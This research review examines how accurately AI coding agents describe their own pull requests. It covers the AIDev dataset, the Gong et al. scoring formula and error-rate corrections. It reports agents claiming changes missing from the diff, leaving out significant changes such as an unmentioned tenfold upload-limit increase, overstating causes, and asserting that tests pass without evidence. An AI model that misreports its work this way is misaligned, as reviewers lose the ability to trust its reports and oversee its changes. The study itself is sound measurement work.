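# Accuracy of coding agents' descriptions of their own pull requests

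## What would make a pull request's description accurate?

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to do programming work. Given an instruction in ordinary language, it reads and edits a project's files, runs commands and acts on the results. Most studies cover OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. An agent can submit its changes to a project as a pull request, with a description of what it changed and tested. Reviewers rely on this description, and its accuracy is separate from the quality of the code.

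The vocabulary comes from Git, a program for tracking versions of files, and GitHub, a website that hosts projects that use Git. A repository contains a project's files and their history. Developers usually work on a branch, a parallel version of the repository, so that the main version stays unchanged. They save their work there in steps called commits. GitHub's glossary defines a commit as an individual change to a file or set of files. A commit usually has a commit message, a brief note on the change. A diff lists the differences between two versions line by line.

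A pull request proposes applying the changes from one branch to another, which is called merging. GitHub's *About pull requests* lists its parts: a conversation, which holds the description; the commits; the results of automated checks; and the diff. Other developers review the pull request by commenting, approving it or asking for changes, and someone merges it if they are satisfied. Many repositories also use continuous integration (CI), which automatically builds the software and runs its tests when someone commits a change. In this report, "description" means the pull request's title and body. It doesn't include commit messages, which an agent writes separately, so one can be accurate when the other isn't.

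### How an agent comes to write the text

Some agents write the code before there is a pull request. OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* describes an agent that edits files and runs tests in an isolated environment, commits the result, and cites terminal logs and test outputs as evidence. The user can then open a pull request. Claude Code writes a pull request when its user asks, and Anthropic's *Common workflows* advises users to review it before submitting it. So the user may have changed the description before anyone else sees it.

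Copilot, by contrast, has often opened the pull request before writing the code. In a guide to assigning issues (bug reports or requests) to the agent, GitHub describes how Copilot opens a branch and a pull request, posts a checklist there that breaks down the issue, and ticks items off as it adds commits. It asks for a review when it finishes. An unticked item is a plan, so it would be unfair to count it as a claim about the code.

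Titles raise a similar difficulty. Before October 2025, the initial title of a Copilot pull request was the user's prompt, according to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent uses better branch names and pull request titles* (2025). A prompt describes the work requested, so if the agent stopped halfway and the title stayed the same, the title would describe changes missing from the diff, even though the agent had never reported the work as done. Descriptions can also go stale, because a pull request keeps changing while reviewers comment on it. GitHub did not announce until 30 July 2025, in *Copilot coding agent keeps pull request titles and bodies up to date* (2025), that Copilot would revise titles and descriptions as it responded to feedback. Most of the pull requests that researchers have examined date from December 2024 to mid-2025, before either change.

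The routine is now less fixed. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* describes an agent that can work on a branch before the user decides to create a pull request. According to GitHub's *Managing pull requests with the /pr command*, Copilot's command-line tool follows the repository's template, if there is one, for the title and description. Such a template may well include a heading for testing, which the agent then has to fill in.

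A fair comparison therefore uses the description and the diff from the same moment. The request for review and the merge are both sensible choices.

### False statements and omissions

An agent's description of a pull request can be inaccurate because it states something false or because it leaves something out. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) treat both as message-code inconsistency, a divergence between the description and the code changes. They use "phantom changes" for cases where the agent describes a change that the diff does not contain, and "scope understated" for cases where the diff contains a significant change that the agent did not mention.

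Omissions are harder to count than false statements. A reviewer can check a written statement, but to identify an omission, they must first decide what the description should have mentioned. No useful description lists every renamed variable, so an omission usually counts only if the missing change is significant, and two careful people can disagree about which changes are.

Counting only false statements would give a perfect score to an agent that wrote nothing. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) raise this problem in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* for work reports, the accounts that agents give their users of what they did in a session. In one of their cases, an agent reported adding a tooltip in seven places, but for one of them, a button on a chart, it had added only the supporting import. A good correction keeps the places the agent did update and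 flags the button. Deleting the whole sentence would remove the true part along with the error.

Gong and colleagues also have a category for placeholder text, such as a body that still reads "I'm starting to work on it". Such text is closer to a missing description than a false one.

Neither brevity nor style makes a description inaccurate in itself. "Fix typo" is an accurate and complete description of a one-word correction. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) measured the length of agents' descriptions and how densely the agents used headers, lists, code blocks, emoji and polite phrases. These measurements can all be made without knowing whether the descriptions are true.

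Automated measures of accuracy don't always separate these things. The score that Gong and colleagues use depends partly on whether the description's length is proportionate to the amount of changed code, and they acknowledge that it may penalise concise but accurate text. In *VeeReview*, Dautovi and Wu (2026) had a language model judge whether pull requests contained evidence of proper checking. They concluded that such a measure partly reflects how an author presents a pull request rather than the checking behind it.

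Reviewers often want to know why a change was necessary, so a description that gives no reason is less useful to them, but it isn't false. If the agent does give a reason, that reason has to be accurate too. Yang and colleagues found agents presenting a suspected cause of a bug as the established one.

### What evidence can settle a claim

A description might say "added unit tests for the parser". (Unit tests are small automated tests of one piece of code, and a parser is the part of a program that reads structured input.) The diff shows whether the new tests are there, but little beyond that. Dautovi and Wu check mechanically for test files in the diff and, if there are none, for existing test files with a related name. They point out that finding such a file does not show that it tests the changed code.

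The description also has to be compared with the right diff. AIDev, the main public dataset of agent pull requests, lists the files in each commit. *Below the Stopwatch* (2026) notes that these lists include commits merged in from the project's main branch. A researcher who relied on the lists alone could credit an agent with other people's work.

A diff can't confirm that "all tests pass", because a test run leaves no trace in it. The evidence is in a CI log or the session log, which records the agent's commands, their outputs and its messages. Outsiders can't always see these. GitHub's *Managing agent sessions* explains that commits by Copilot's cloud agent link to session logs, which anyone with access to the repository can see, while sessions on a developer's own machine are not shared by default. CI may also not have run. According to GitHub's current documentation, automated workflows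 do not start by default when Copilot pushes changes to a pull request; a person has to approve them. "All tests pass" may then refer to a run in the agent's own temporary environment that CI has not yet repeated.

The log also has to match the claim. A successful run from before the last edit is weak evidence about the final code, and a run of twelve selected tests does not support a claim that all tests pass. Without a log, the claim is neither confirmed nor refuted. Dautovi and Wu likewise note that any check missing from the pull request may have happened elsewhere.

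"Fixes the crash" is a claim about how the software will behave, so checking it means running the software or waiting for users to do so. Yang and colleagues open with an example. A user reported errors about missing database tables. The agent added calls to set the tables up and wrote that this ensured they would exist in time. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent had added the calls, but the routine they used discarded every database command because each chunk of commands began with a comment. Claims about speed also have to be checked by running the code. *Below the Stopwatch* ran workloads on the code before and after agents' changes, and counted a signal as changed only if it shifted by at least 10% in the claimed direction and every run of the new code was further in that direction than every run of the old.

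These boundaries are a little blurry. A patient reader could have found the flaw in the database routine by reading the code, without starting the server. But it is easier to show by reading that a fix is wrong than to confirm that it works.

A claim that the evidence contradicts is also different from one that goes further than the evidence supports. Yang and colleagues count both as unfaithful, but note that a claim without enough support is not necessarily false. They left 56 of the 395 disputed claims they collected unresolved because the records did not establish the relevant state of the work.

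### An invented example

The following project and pull request are invented. A small web service lets people upload contact lists, and it crashes when a list contains an empty row. An agent gets the job of fixing it and opens a pull request with this description:

> Fixes the crash on uploads with empty rows. The parser now skips empty rows. Added unit tests for the parser. Updated the README. All tests pass.

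The diff changes four files. A new condition in `parser.py` skips any row without values. Two new tests in `test_parser.py` each give the parser a list with an empty row. A new line in `CHANGELOG.md` records the fix. The change to `settings.py` raises the service's maximum upload size from 5 megabytes to 50.

| Claim | Evidence in the diff | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes the crash on uploads with empty rows | A plausible edit to `parser.py`, but nothing about how the service behaves | Not decidable from the diff |
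| The parser now skips empty rows | The new condition in `parser.py` | Supported |
| Added unit tests for the parser | Two new tests in `test_parser.py` | Supported |
| Updated the README | The README is not among the four files | Contradicted |
| All tests pass | None | Not decidable from the diff |

A log of the full test suite running on the final commit would show whether the last claim is true. To check the first, someone would have to upload a list with an empty row to the old version and then to the new one.

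The description omits the tenfold increase in the upload limit, which could matter a good deal for memory use or security, and nothing in its five sentences would lead a reviewer to expect it. The agent also didn't mention the changelog line, but that line only repeats the fix, and few people would consider leaving it out a fault. Adding the missing README change would make the fourth claim true, but the description would still omit the upload limit.

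### The share of claims and the share of descriptions

The diff shows that one of this description's five claims is false, an error rate of 20%. Excluding the two claims the diff can't settle raises the rate to one in three. If it later turned out that a test was failing and the service still crashed, those two claims would also be false, and the rate would be three in five. But a count of descriptions with at least one false claim would go up by one in all three cases.

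The two rates can differ widely. Suppose ten descriptions make five claims each, and five of the fifty claims are false. The share of false claims is 10%, but the share of descriptions containing one could be anywhere from 10%, if all five are in the same description, to 50%, if each is in a different one. The share of descriptions with a false claim also depends on their length. If each claim has the same independent chance *p* of being false, a description with *n* claims has a chance of 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> of containing at least one false claim. With *p* at 5%, that is about 23% for five claims and 64% for twenty. An agent that writes long descriptions will therefore look worse on this measure than an equally careful agent that writes short ones.

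The gap appears in real work reports that Yang and colleagues examined from SWE-chat, a collection of developers' conversations with coding agents that Baumann and colleagues released in 2026. Of 435 reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one unfaithful claim. Yang and colleagues also tested an automated detector on 409 of the reports, and its accuracy figures imply that about 484 of 2,356 claims (20.5%) were unfaithful.

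That is nearly six claims per report. If unfaithful claims occurred independently at that rate, about 73% of reports would contain at least one, roughly twice the share Yang and colleagues found. Some of the difference may come from reports varying in length, but the errors also cluster. Of the 162 affected reports, 100 had two or more, so a reader who finds one unfaithful claim has good reason to check the rest of the report.

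## Which agent pull requests have been studied?

Most research on agents' pull requests uses AIDev, a dataset that three researchers at Queen's University in Canada built by searching GitHub for traces of coding agents. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) presented the first release in July 2025. That release contained 456,535 pull requests from 61,453 repositories, collected up to 22 June of that year.

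The same researchers' next version, *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), is about twice as large. It covers 932,791 pull requests by five agents in 116,211 repositories, with a cut-off of 1 August 2025. For most of these, the dataset has the title, the body and basic facts such as the dates and the outcome, but no diff. It includes diffs, commits and reviews only for a curated subset of 33,596 pull requests, from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars. (GitHub users star projects they like or want to find again, so researchers treat stars as a rough measure of popularity.) To compare descriptions with code, researchers therefore have to start from the curated subset or download the code separately.

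A later release adds a sixth agent, Google Jules. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data*, downloaded it on 30 August 2026 and found 71,677 curated pull requests from 6,673 repositories, the latest from October 2025. Sohail, Kurmantayev and colleagues (2026), in *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories*, evidently describe the same release, since their counts of repositories and Copilot pull requests match. They call it version 4 and say the full release contains 2.7 million pull requests, running to November 2025.

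These versions are easy to confuse. Researchers have used the name "AIDev-pop" for both the curated subset and the first release's much smaller set of 7,122 pull requests from repositories with at least 500 stars. *How Humans, Bots, and Agents Communicate About Vulnerabilities in Pull Requests* (2026) mistakenly applies the 500-star threshold to the later subset and gives a total of 33,078, which is 518 too low. The archive record of version 3, *AIDev* (2025), is dated 5 November 2025, but the pull requests in that version still end on 1 August.

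### Mostly Codex

The table shows how many pull requests each agent supplied. Khosravani and Mockus (2026) break down the full second release in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, and *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) breaks down the release's curated subset.

| Agent | First release | Second release | Curated subset of the second release | Curated records, August 2026 download |
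|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 411,621 | 814,522 | 21,799 (64.9%) | 35,521 (49.6%) |
| GitHub Copilot | 16,531 | 50,447 | 4,970 (14.8%) | 23,496 (32.8%) |
| Devin | 24,893 | 29,744 | 4,827 (14.4%) | 6,172 (8.6%) |
| Cursor | 1,981 | 32,941 | 1,541 (4.6%) | 4,059 (5.7%) |
| Claude Code | 1,509 | 5,137 | 459 (1.4%) | 1,942 (2.7%) |
| Google Jules | – | – | – | 487 (0.7%) |
| Total | 456,535 | 932,791 | 33,596 | 71,677 |

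Codex launched on 16 May 2025, and the newest pull request in the curated subset dates from 30 July, so almost two thirds of the subset comes from Codex's first eleven weeks. Filtering can raise Codex's share further. Gong and colleagues kept only closed pull requests with permissive licences and common task types, and Codex supplied 16,779 of the 23,247 that remained, or 72%. An error rate for the whole sample therefore mostly reflects Codex, and an error rate for Claude Code would be based on only 220 pull requests.

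Pooling agents can even reverse a result. Yu and colleagues compared pull requests with and without a "Co-Authored-By" line, which names a second author, in their commits. Across all agents, developers merged 55.6% of the pull requests with the line and 77.5% of those without it. But Codex rarely adds the line, and developers merged 82.9% of Codex's pull requests. When Yu and colleagues removed Codex, the pull requests with the line had the higher merge rate, by 23.7 percentage points. A pooled comparison of descriptions could go wrong in the same way. The overall error rate could also change between releases even if every agent's own rate stayed the same, because Copilot's share is more than twice as large in the later release.

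### How the researchers recognise an agent

Li and colleagues had to infer from traces on GitHub which pull requests came from agents, using searches listed in their first paper. For Codex, Copilot and Cursor, they looked for branch names beginning with "codex/", "copilot/" or "cursor/", and for Copilot they also checked the account name. They found Devin's pull requests through its bot account. For Claude Code, they searched the text of pull requests for "Co-Authored-By: Claude".

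None of the searches in the first AIDev paper uses a label, though later papers sometimes describe the searches differently. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), for example, lists bot accounts, labels attached by the agents' platforms, and commit metadata. Such labels do exist, and Robbes, Matricon and colleagues found about 2.3 million matches for a "codex" label in October 2025 in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026).

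AIDev's classification rules also seem to have changed. *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (Peng, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) reproduced them for its own collection. In that version, an agent's own account is confirmed evidence, a "codex/" or "cursor/" branch is only probable evidence, and a "Co-Authored-By" line alone indicates AI assistance. So a Claude Code pull request that qualified for AIDev's first release might not count as an agent pull request under these rules.

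The Claude Code search selects pull requests by their text, which is a particular drawback for studies of descriptions. If a developer rewrites the description and deletes the "Co-Authored-By" line, the search misses that pull request. The sample may well contain more unedited agent text than Claude Code's pull requests in general.

The search also misses a lot of Claude Code's work, as the programmer Simon Willison warned about searches of this kind. Khosravani and Mockus looked for traces in commits instead. For the period that AIDev covers, they found Claude Code in 7,102 repositories, compared with 1,915 in AIDev, and they calculate that a census of pull requests misses 79% of the repositories they found. That figure probably overstates the loss for studies of descriptions, because some developers commit an agent's work directly, without a pull request to describe it.

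### Who wrote the description?

A "codex/" branch is much stronger evidence of where the code came from than of who wrote the description. Copilot and Devin post from their own bot accounts. Russo (2026) explains in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* that pull requests from Codex, Cursor and Claude Code appear under the name of whoever started the agent. By the counts in the table, 23,799 of the 33,596 curated pull requests (71%) came from a person's account.

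In those cases, the agent may have written the description, the developer may have written it, or the developer may have edited the agent's version, and AIDev doesn't record which. If the description mentions a test that isn't in the diff, the agent may have invented the test, or the developer may have removed it without updating the description. An accurate description is just as hard to credit to the agent, because the developer may have corrected it.

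The bot accounts make it clearer, but not certain, who wrote a description. Sohail and colleagues say that Copilot's first version of a pull request's body contains its work plan, the text of the issue and any extra instructions from the developer. Part of a description posted by Copilot may therefore be a person's account of the problem, which a careless checker could mistake for the agent's account of the solution.

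AIDev has only one title and one body for each pull request, so it doesn't show what anyone changed in them. GitHub keeps the edit history of the body, and Sohail and colleagues retrieved it for Copilot's pull requests to recover the initial plans. This method could also show how a description developed, but they used it to study how developers work with Copilot and did not check whether the descriptions were accurate.

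### What is missing from the records

AIDev has no session records, so researchers can't use it to check a claim such as "all tests pass". Sohail and colleagues collected such records for one agent, Copilot, from the public session pages of 7,581 pull requests. They note that most other agents leave no public logs.

Many descriptions could also have become outdated during review. In 42% of the pull requests that Sohail and colleagues studied, a developer's comment led Copilot to do further work. Those pull requests date from August 2025 or later, after GitHub announced that Copilot would keep its descriptions up to date. Nearly all the Copilot pull requests in the older curated subset predate that announcement.

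Some pull requests were also unfinished when data collection ended. Russo found that the last merge or closure in the curated subset came less than four hours after the newest pull request was opened. A Copilot pull request opened late in the collection could therefore appear with its plan but little of its code. Gong and colleagues studied only closed pull requests, which excludes those still in progress but keeps any that a developer closed half-finished.

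Even the diffs need careful handling, because they can include changes merged in from a project's main branch. In a pilot study, Peng and colleagues collected 15,284 records of changed files from 428 performance-related pull requests by agents and people, and discarded 10,166 of the records because they came from merge commits. Researchers who kept such records could fault a description for omitting changes that its author never made.

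A shortened diff would cause the opposite error, since a claim about a change the agent did make would look unimplemented. Li and colleagues do not say whether the stored text of very large changes is complete, so a claim that seems to have no matching code is worth checking on GitHub before counting it as false.

The task-type labels, such as "bug fix" or "documentation", deserve similar caution. According to Khosravani and Mockus, a language model assigned them from the titles. If a title misdescribes the change, the label probably does too, so comparing the description with the label could miss the error.

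### Comparing agents with each other and with people

The agents mostly work in different repositories. Russo found that only 8.3% of the curated repositories had received pull requests from two or more of the five agents. The pull requests are also concentrated in the busiest repositories, with the 404 that have at least ten agent pull requests accounting for 27,958 of the 33,596, or 83%. In the later release, Devin's 6,172 pull requests come from 336 repositories, an average of 18 per repository, compared with about six for Copilot.

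A project can influence how people and agents write descriptions, for example through a template or reviewers who insist on a proper account of the tests. If one agent's descriptions look better than another's, the reason may be the projects that use it. Russo found that differences between repositories accounted for about two fifths of the variation in how long agent pull requests took to be merged or closed, even after he controlled for the agent, the change and the project's observable features. He did not measure the accuracy of descriptions. Comparing agents within the same repositories would be fairer, although few repositories allow it.

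The comparison with people has a similar flaw. AIDev includes a set of human pull requests, 6,628 according to the first paper and 6,618 in the version that later studies used. Li and colleagues drew them from repositories with at least 500 stars, whereas the agent pull requests in the curated subset come from repositories with more than 100. More popular projects may have stricter rules and more demanding reviewers, so project popularity may explain part of any difference between people and agents. The two sets cover similar periods, which *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* gives as January to June 2025 for the human pull requests and December 2024 to July 2025 for the agents'. The human set came without detailed commit data, so the researchers in that study had to download the changes from GitHub before they could compare them with the descriptions.

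"Human" here means only that the researchers found no sign of an agent. Russo points out that a person may have used an assistant that left no trace. Peng and colleagues applied a stricter filter to 28,127 performance-related pull requests that had been classed as human, and removed 3,447 (12%) that showed signs of bots or AI. Their collection runs to June 2026, so the share in early 2025 may have been lower.

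Russo used a better design, taking up to 200 human pull requests from each of the repositories the agents contributed to, over the same period. That removes the mismatch in stars, but he studied waiting times and outcomes and did not examine the accuracy of the descriptions.

### Newer collections

By December 2026, the newest pull request in the curated subset was sixteen months old. Most of the agents have kept their names, but their models and instructions have changed, so an error rate from this subset applies to the agents of early and mid-2025.

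For a newer collection, Peng and colleagues extended the search of AIDev's 2,807 repositories to 1 June 2026, found 78,696 agent pull requests, and studied those about performance. Another newer collection, from Khosravani and Mockus, has commits up to April 2026. Claude Code accounts for half of the agent commits they counted from December 2025 onwards. This collection has commit messages but no pull request descriptions to check.

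*Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) covers 114,134 merged pull requests from 391 Java repositories, including 18,375 that were agent-assisted. Claude Code contributed to 5,387 (29%) of the agent-assisted pull requests, compared with 1.4% of those in AIDev's curated subset. However, the projects are very different from those in that subset, with a median of three stars per repository. The study is about tests and does not check whether the descriptions are accurate.

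No study has yet used any of these newer collections for a general comparison of descriptions with diffs. The closest recent evidence comes from the work reports in SWE-chat, which may never have been used as pull-request descriptions.

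## How often does a description fail to match its diff?

The main estimate comes from Gong and colleagues, who studied 23,247 agent pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025 and flagged 406 (1.7%) whose descriptions matched the code changes poorly. They scored the descriptions with a formula that mostly catches those that get the kind of change wrong. A description with one false claim among several true ones will usually pass, so 1.7% is not the share of descriptions that contain an error.

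### From 33,596 pull requests to 23,247

Gong and colleagues filtered AIDev's curated subset by three conditions. The pull request had to be closed, which on GitHub includes being merged. Its repository had to use the MIT or Apache 2.0 licence, which both allow code reuse with few restrictions. Its task had to be one of the six most common types: features, bug fixes, documentation, tests, refactoring (restructuring code without changing its behaviour) and chores (routine upkeep, such as library updates).

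The six task types cover 95.2% of pull requests, so the closure and licence conditions must have removed most of the 10,349 that dropped out. About 77% of Codex's curated pull requests remained, compared with 60% of Devin's, 54% of Copilot's, 48% of Claude Code's and 44% of Cursor's. The licence condition has no obvious connection with accuracy, but it excludes whole projects and whatever practices are common in them.

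### How the score works

The idea comes from research on commit messages. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CodeFuse-CommitEval*, built a benchmark (a standard set of test cases) for how well language models detect commit messages that are inconsistent with their diffs. Gong and colleagues applied the same notion to the title and body of a pull request, but they used a formula for the large count instead of asking a language model for a verdict:

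*s* = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file type + 0.3 × task type

The result lies between 0 and 1, and a higher score means a better match. They flagged every pull request that scored below 0.61.

The scope component compares the length of the description with the code churn, the amount of code the pull request adds and removes. A one-sentence description of a 2,000-line change would score poorly. An adequate description could also score poorly if the churn included code merged in from the project's main branch.

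The file-type component checks whether the agent changed the kinds of file that the description mentions. If the description mentions tests, for example, the diff should contain a test file. Gong and colleagues gave this component the largest weight because it provides the most concrete evidence of a mismatch.

The task-type component compares the description's wording with the pull request's label, such as "bug fix". Because those labels come from the titles, a pull request that adds a feature but is titled as a bug fix could still receive a full score.

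A few invented cases show how the weights work. The paper describes the components in words and does not give a formula for each, so the file-type score here is assumed to be the share of mentioned file types that the agent changed.

| Case | Scope | File type | Task type | Score | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions tests, but no test file changed | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.60 | Yes |
| Mentions tests and documentation, but only tests changed | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.80 | No |
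| Much too short for the change, otherwise fine | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.70 | No |
| Too short, and the wording fits the label badly | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.58 | Yes |

A file-type score of zero always triggers a flag, because the other two components can contribute at most 0.60. A half-right description scores 0.80, well above the cut-off, if the other components get full marks. This is a serious gap, because a busy reviewer is likely to miss a partly false description. A description also cannot fail on length alone or on wording alone.

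The invented pull request from the first section would probably also pass, even though its description mentions a README change that isn't in the diff and omits a tenfold increase in the upload limit. It would get at least half marks for file type because the description mentions tests and the diff contains them. It might get full marks, since a simple check could count the diff's changelog as documentation. The higher upload limit would hardly affect the score because it changes only one line. None of the three components can check the claim that "All tests pass."

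A description can be false even when it names the right kind of file. For example, an agent might write that it added a test for empty rows when the test covers something else. The description would still be scored as fully correct on file type, because the diff contains a test file.

Another problem with the cut-off is that a description that fails the file-type check completely but is otherwise perfect scores 0.60, only 0.01 too low to pass. Gong and colleagues cross-validated the cut-off by choosing it repeatedly, leaving out a different fifth of the labelled data each time. The average was 0.606, with a standard deviation of 0.008, so a cut-off of 0.60, which would have let that description pass, would not have been surprising. They also tried cut-offs from 0.55 to 0.65 and found that the ranking of the agents stayed the same. This supports the ranking more than the total, which can change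 a good deal without any agent overtaking another.

### What the score flagged

| Agent | Pull requests | Flagged | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 2,675 | 234 | 8.7% | 7.7–9.9% |
| Cursor | 682 | 31 | 4.5% | 3.2–6.4% |
| Claude Code | 220 | 2 | 0.9% | 0.2–3.3% |
| OpenAI Codex | 16,779 | 128 | 0.8% | 0.6–0.9% |
| Devin | 2,891 | 11 | 0.4% | 0.2–0.7% |
| All | 23,247 | 406 | 1.7% | 1.6–1.9% |

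Copilot wrote 12% of these pull requests but accounts for 58% of the flags. Without it, the overall rate would be 0.8%. Copilot's share is larger in the August 2026 download of AIDev, at about a third of the curated records. If each agent kept its rate from the table, the overall rate there would be about 3.6%, twice the published rate, though Copilot's own rate may well have changed since.

Copilot's high rate may come partly from pull requests that it opened with a plan and developers closed before it wrote much code. Developers merged only 8 of the 234 flagged Copilot pull requests, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Gong and colleagues also advise reviewers to check first that the diff isn't empty.

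The rates varied less by type of task. Chores had the highest rate, at 4.0% (24 of 600), followed by refactoring at 3.5% (54 of 1,553), bug fixes at 2.1% (113 of 5,319) and features at 1.5%. Documentation and tests both had a rate of 1.0%.

The formula itself may explain some of this. An agent whose task is to write tests will mention tests and change test files, so it scores well on file type almost automatically. Chores can score low because updating one library may rewrite a long lockfile, the file that records the exact version of every library a project uses. "Update dependencies" may then look far too short for the amount of changed code. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026), a study of the fixes that follow merged pull requests, reports that lockfiles, changelogs and generated files change in nearly every pull request.

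The agents also differed widely on tests, despite the low overall rate. Copilot's rate on test tasks was 13.7%, one of its worst. But the score flagged only 20 test pull requests across all five agents, so Copilot can't have had more than about 150 test pull requests, and a few more or fewer flags would change its rate noticeably.

Small numbers are an even bigger problem for Claude Code, whose 0.9% represents two pull requests. The interval runs from 0.2% to 3.3%, so these data can't show whether its descriptions were better or worse than Codex's. Cursor's interval is also wide, but well above those of Codex and Devin.

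The intervals understate the uncertainty because they treat every pull request as independent, even when many come from the same project. Dautovi and Wu drew a sample from the same curated subset and matched it with human pull requests, and one repository supplied 24.8% of the data. If most of Cursor's 31 flags came from two or three projects, they would reflect those projects more than Cursor.

### How the score compares with human judgement

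Two of the researchers labelled 600 pull requests by hand as aligned, partially aligned or misaligned. Their agreement was high, with a kappa of 0.892. Kappa is 1 when two people always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. Agreement in this kind of work can be much lower, and Dautovi and Wu measured a kappa of 0.154 when two people answered a harder question, whether each of 25 pull requests contained suitable evidence of checking.

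Gong and colleagues report that the score had a precision of 0.742 and a recall of 0.548. Precision is the share of flagged descriptions that really were misaligned, and recall is the share of misaligned descriptions that the score flagged. The paper does not print the underlying counts, but the precision and recall of the three methods that it compares fit only one number of misaligned descriptions, 42. The counts for the main score would then be:

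| | Misaligned | Aligned or partially aligned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 23 | 8 | 31 |
| Not flagged | 19 | 550 | 569 |
| Total | 42 | 558 | 600 |

About a quarter of the flags were false alarms, and the score missed nearly half of the misaligned descriptions. Both figures rest on few cases. Even if the 600 were a simple random sample, the 95% intervals would run from 57% to 86% for precision and from 40% to 69% for recall.

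The figures may also slightly overstate the method's accuracy, because Gong and colleagues chose the cut-off using the same 600 labelled pull requests on which they report precision and recall. They chose the cut-off with the best F1 score, an average of precision and recall that is low if either is low. Testing it on newly labelled pull requests would have been stricter. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, for example, a language model decided whether one pull request fixed another, and a researcher then labelled 100 newly sampled pairs to check the model's judgements.

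Gong and colleagues also tried an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. This method flagged 60.0% of the 23,247 pull requests. Among the 600, it correctly flagged 33 misaligned descriptions, ten more than the main score did, but it also raised 365 false alarms, for a precision of 0.083. There were so many false alarms probably because prose and code look different even when they agree.

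Requiring both methods to agree didn't help much. By the same inferred counts, it removed two of the eight false alarms but also lost four of the 23 correct flags.

The 60% figure therefore doesn't show that most descriptions are wrong. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) also measured the similarity of descriptions and diffs, and concluded that agents' descriptions were generally consistent with the code. Its method differs in detail from the embedding test, but a similarity value from either means little until someone has checked which values go with false descriptions.

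### Correcting the 1.7%

If the precision measured in the labelled sample holds for all 23,247 pull requests, about 301 of the 406 flags are correct, which is 1.3% of the pull requests. A full count would also include the mismatched descriptions that the score missed, but their number is much less certain.

The sample contains 19 misaligned descriptions that were not flagged. Its 31 flagged pull requests represent 406 in the full set, or about 13 each. If each missed description represents the same number, the full set contains about 249 misses. Adding the 301 correct flags gives about 550 misaligned descriptions, or 2.4%. Dividing 301 by the recall of 0.548 gives nearly the same total.

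But the score did not flag those 19. The 569 unflagged pull requests in the sample represent 22,841, or about 40 each. If each of the 19 also represents about 40, there are about 763 misses and 1,064 misaligned descriptions in total, or 4.6%.

The two estimates differ because the sample is stratified. Gong and colleagues grouped the pull requests by agent, task type and score range, and drew cases from these groups. This is a good way to get enough low-scoring cases to set a cut-off, but it overrepresents them. About 5% of the sample scored below 0.61, three times the share in the full set. The share of misaligned descriptions in the sample, 42 of 600 or 7%, therefore can't serve as an estimate for all the pull requests.

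The 2.4% rate is probably too low because it weights missed and flagged descriptions equally, although the researchers sampled the flagged ones about three times as heavily. The 4.6% rate may be too high. If many of the 19 had scores just above the cut-off, and the researchers also sampled that range heavily, each would represent fewer than 40 pull requests.

Neither figure is a firm limit, though. If the researchers had drawn 120 cases from each agent, each labelled Codex pull request would represent about 140 others on average, while each Claude Code pull request would represent fewer than two. A missed Codex description with a high score might represent several hundred. If one of the 19 represented 400, it would add 1.7 percentage points to the rate, as much as the entire published figure. A proper correction requires the size of each group and the number of cases drawn from it. Gong and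 colleagues say that the way they set the cut-off weakens any claim about the absolute rate.

The correction also affects the comparison between agents. If about 105 of the 406 flags are false alarms, roughly 0.5% of all the pull requests were wrongly flagged. If false alarms were equally common for every agent, an agent with perfectly accurate descriptions would still have a rate of about 0.5%. Devin's rate was 0.4% and Codex's was 0.8%, so the score can barely distinguish either of them from an agent that made no mistakes, though it could also have missed many of their errors. False alarms at that rate would explain only a small part of Copilot's 8.7%.

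### Partly false descriptions

All of these figures, including the corrected ones, count a "partially aligned" description as aligned. Gong and colleagues chose this rule to identify only the clear failures. The figures therefore leave out partial mismatches, which is a large omission for someone deciding whether to rely on a description.

To study the types of error, they later labelled another 374 flagged pull requests, bringing the total to 974, and found that 432 of the 974 were partially aligned or misaligned. Because only 374 were added, at least 58 of the 432 must come from the original 600. Since 42 of the 600 were misaligned, at least 16 were partially aligned, and including them would raise the number of faulty descriptions in the original sample by at least 38%.

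The true number is probably higher. If the precision of 0.742 also held for the additional 374, about 277 of them were misaligned. If the rest had no problems, about 155 of the original 600 were at least partly misaligned, more than a quarter of the sample. That share doesn't apply to the full set either, because of how the researchers chose the 600, but it suggests that partly false or incomplete descriptions may be considerably more common than thoroughly misleading ones.

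### Later counts

Apparently nobody has repeated this count on newer pull requests, or split a large sample of agents' descriptions into claims and checked each one against the diff. *Documentation Drift in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) covers 29,669 pull requests from AIDev, but it measures whether agents update a project's documentation when they change its code. An agent that leaves the documentation out of date can still describe its pull request accurately.

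The closest claim-by-claim evidence concerns what agents tell their users during a session. In *Between the Commits*, Leith (2026) checked the claims in Claude's responses against the project itself, a 21,000-line program that Claude wrote over several weeks. Claude was right 94.3% of the time when it reported or verified a fact, 89.3% when it diagnosed the cause of a problem, and 79.4% when it proposed a design change. Roughly one response in four or five contained at least one error. The study covers one project with one user, and many of the responses were explanations or advice, which a pull request's description may not contain.

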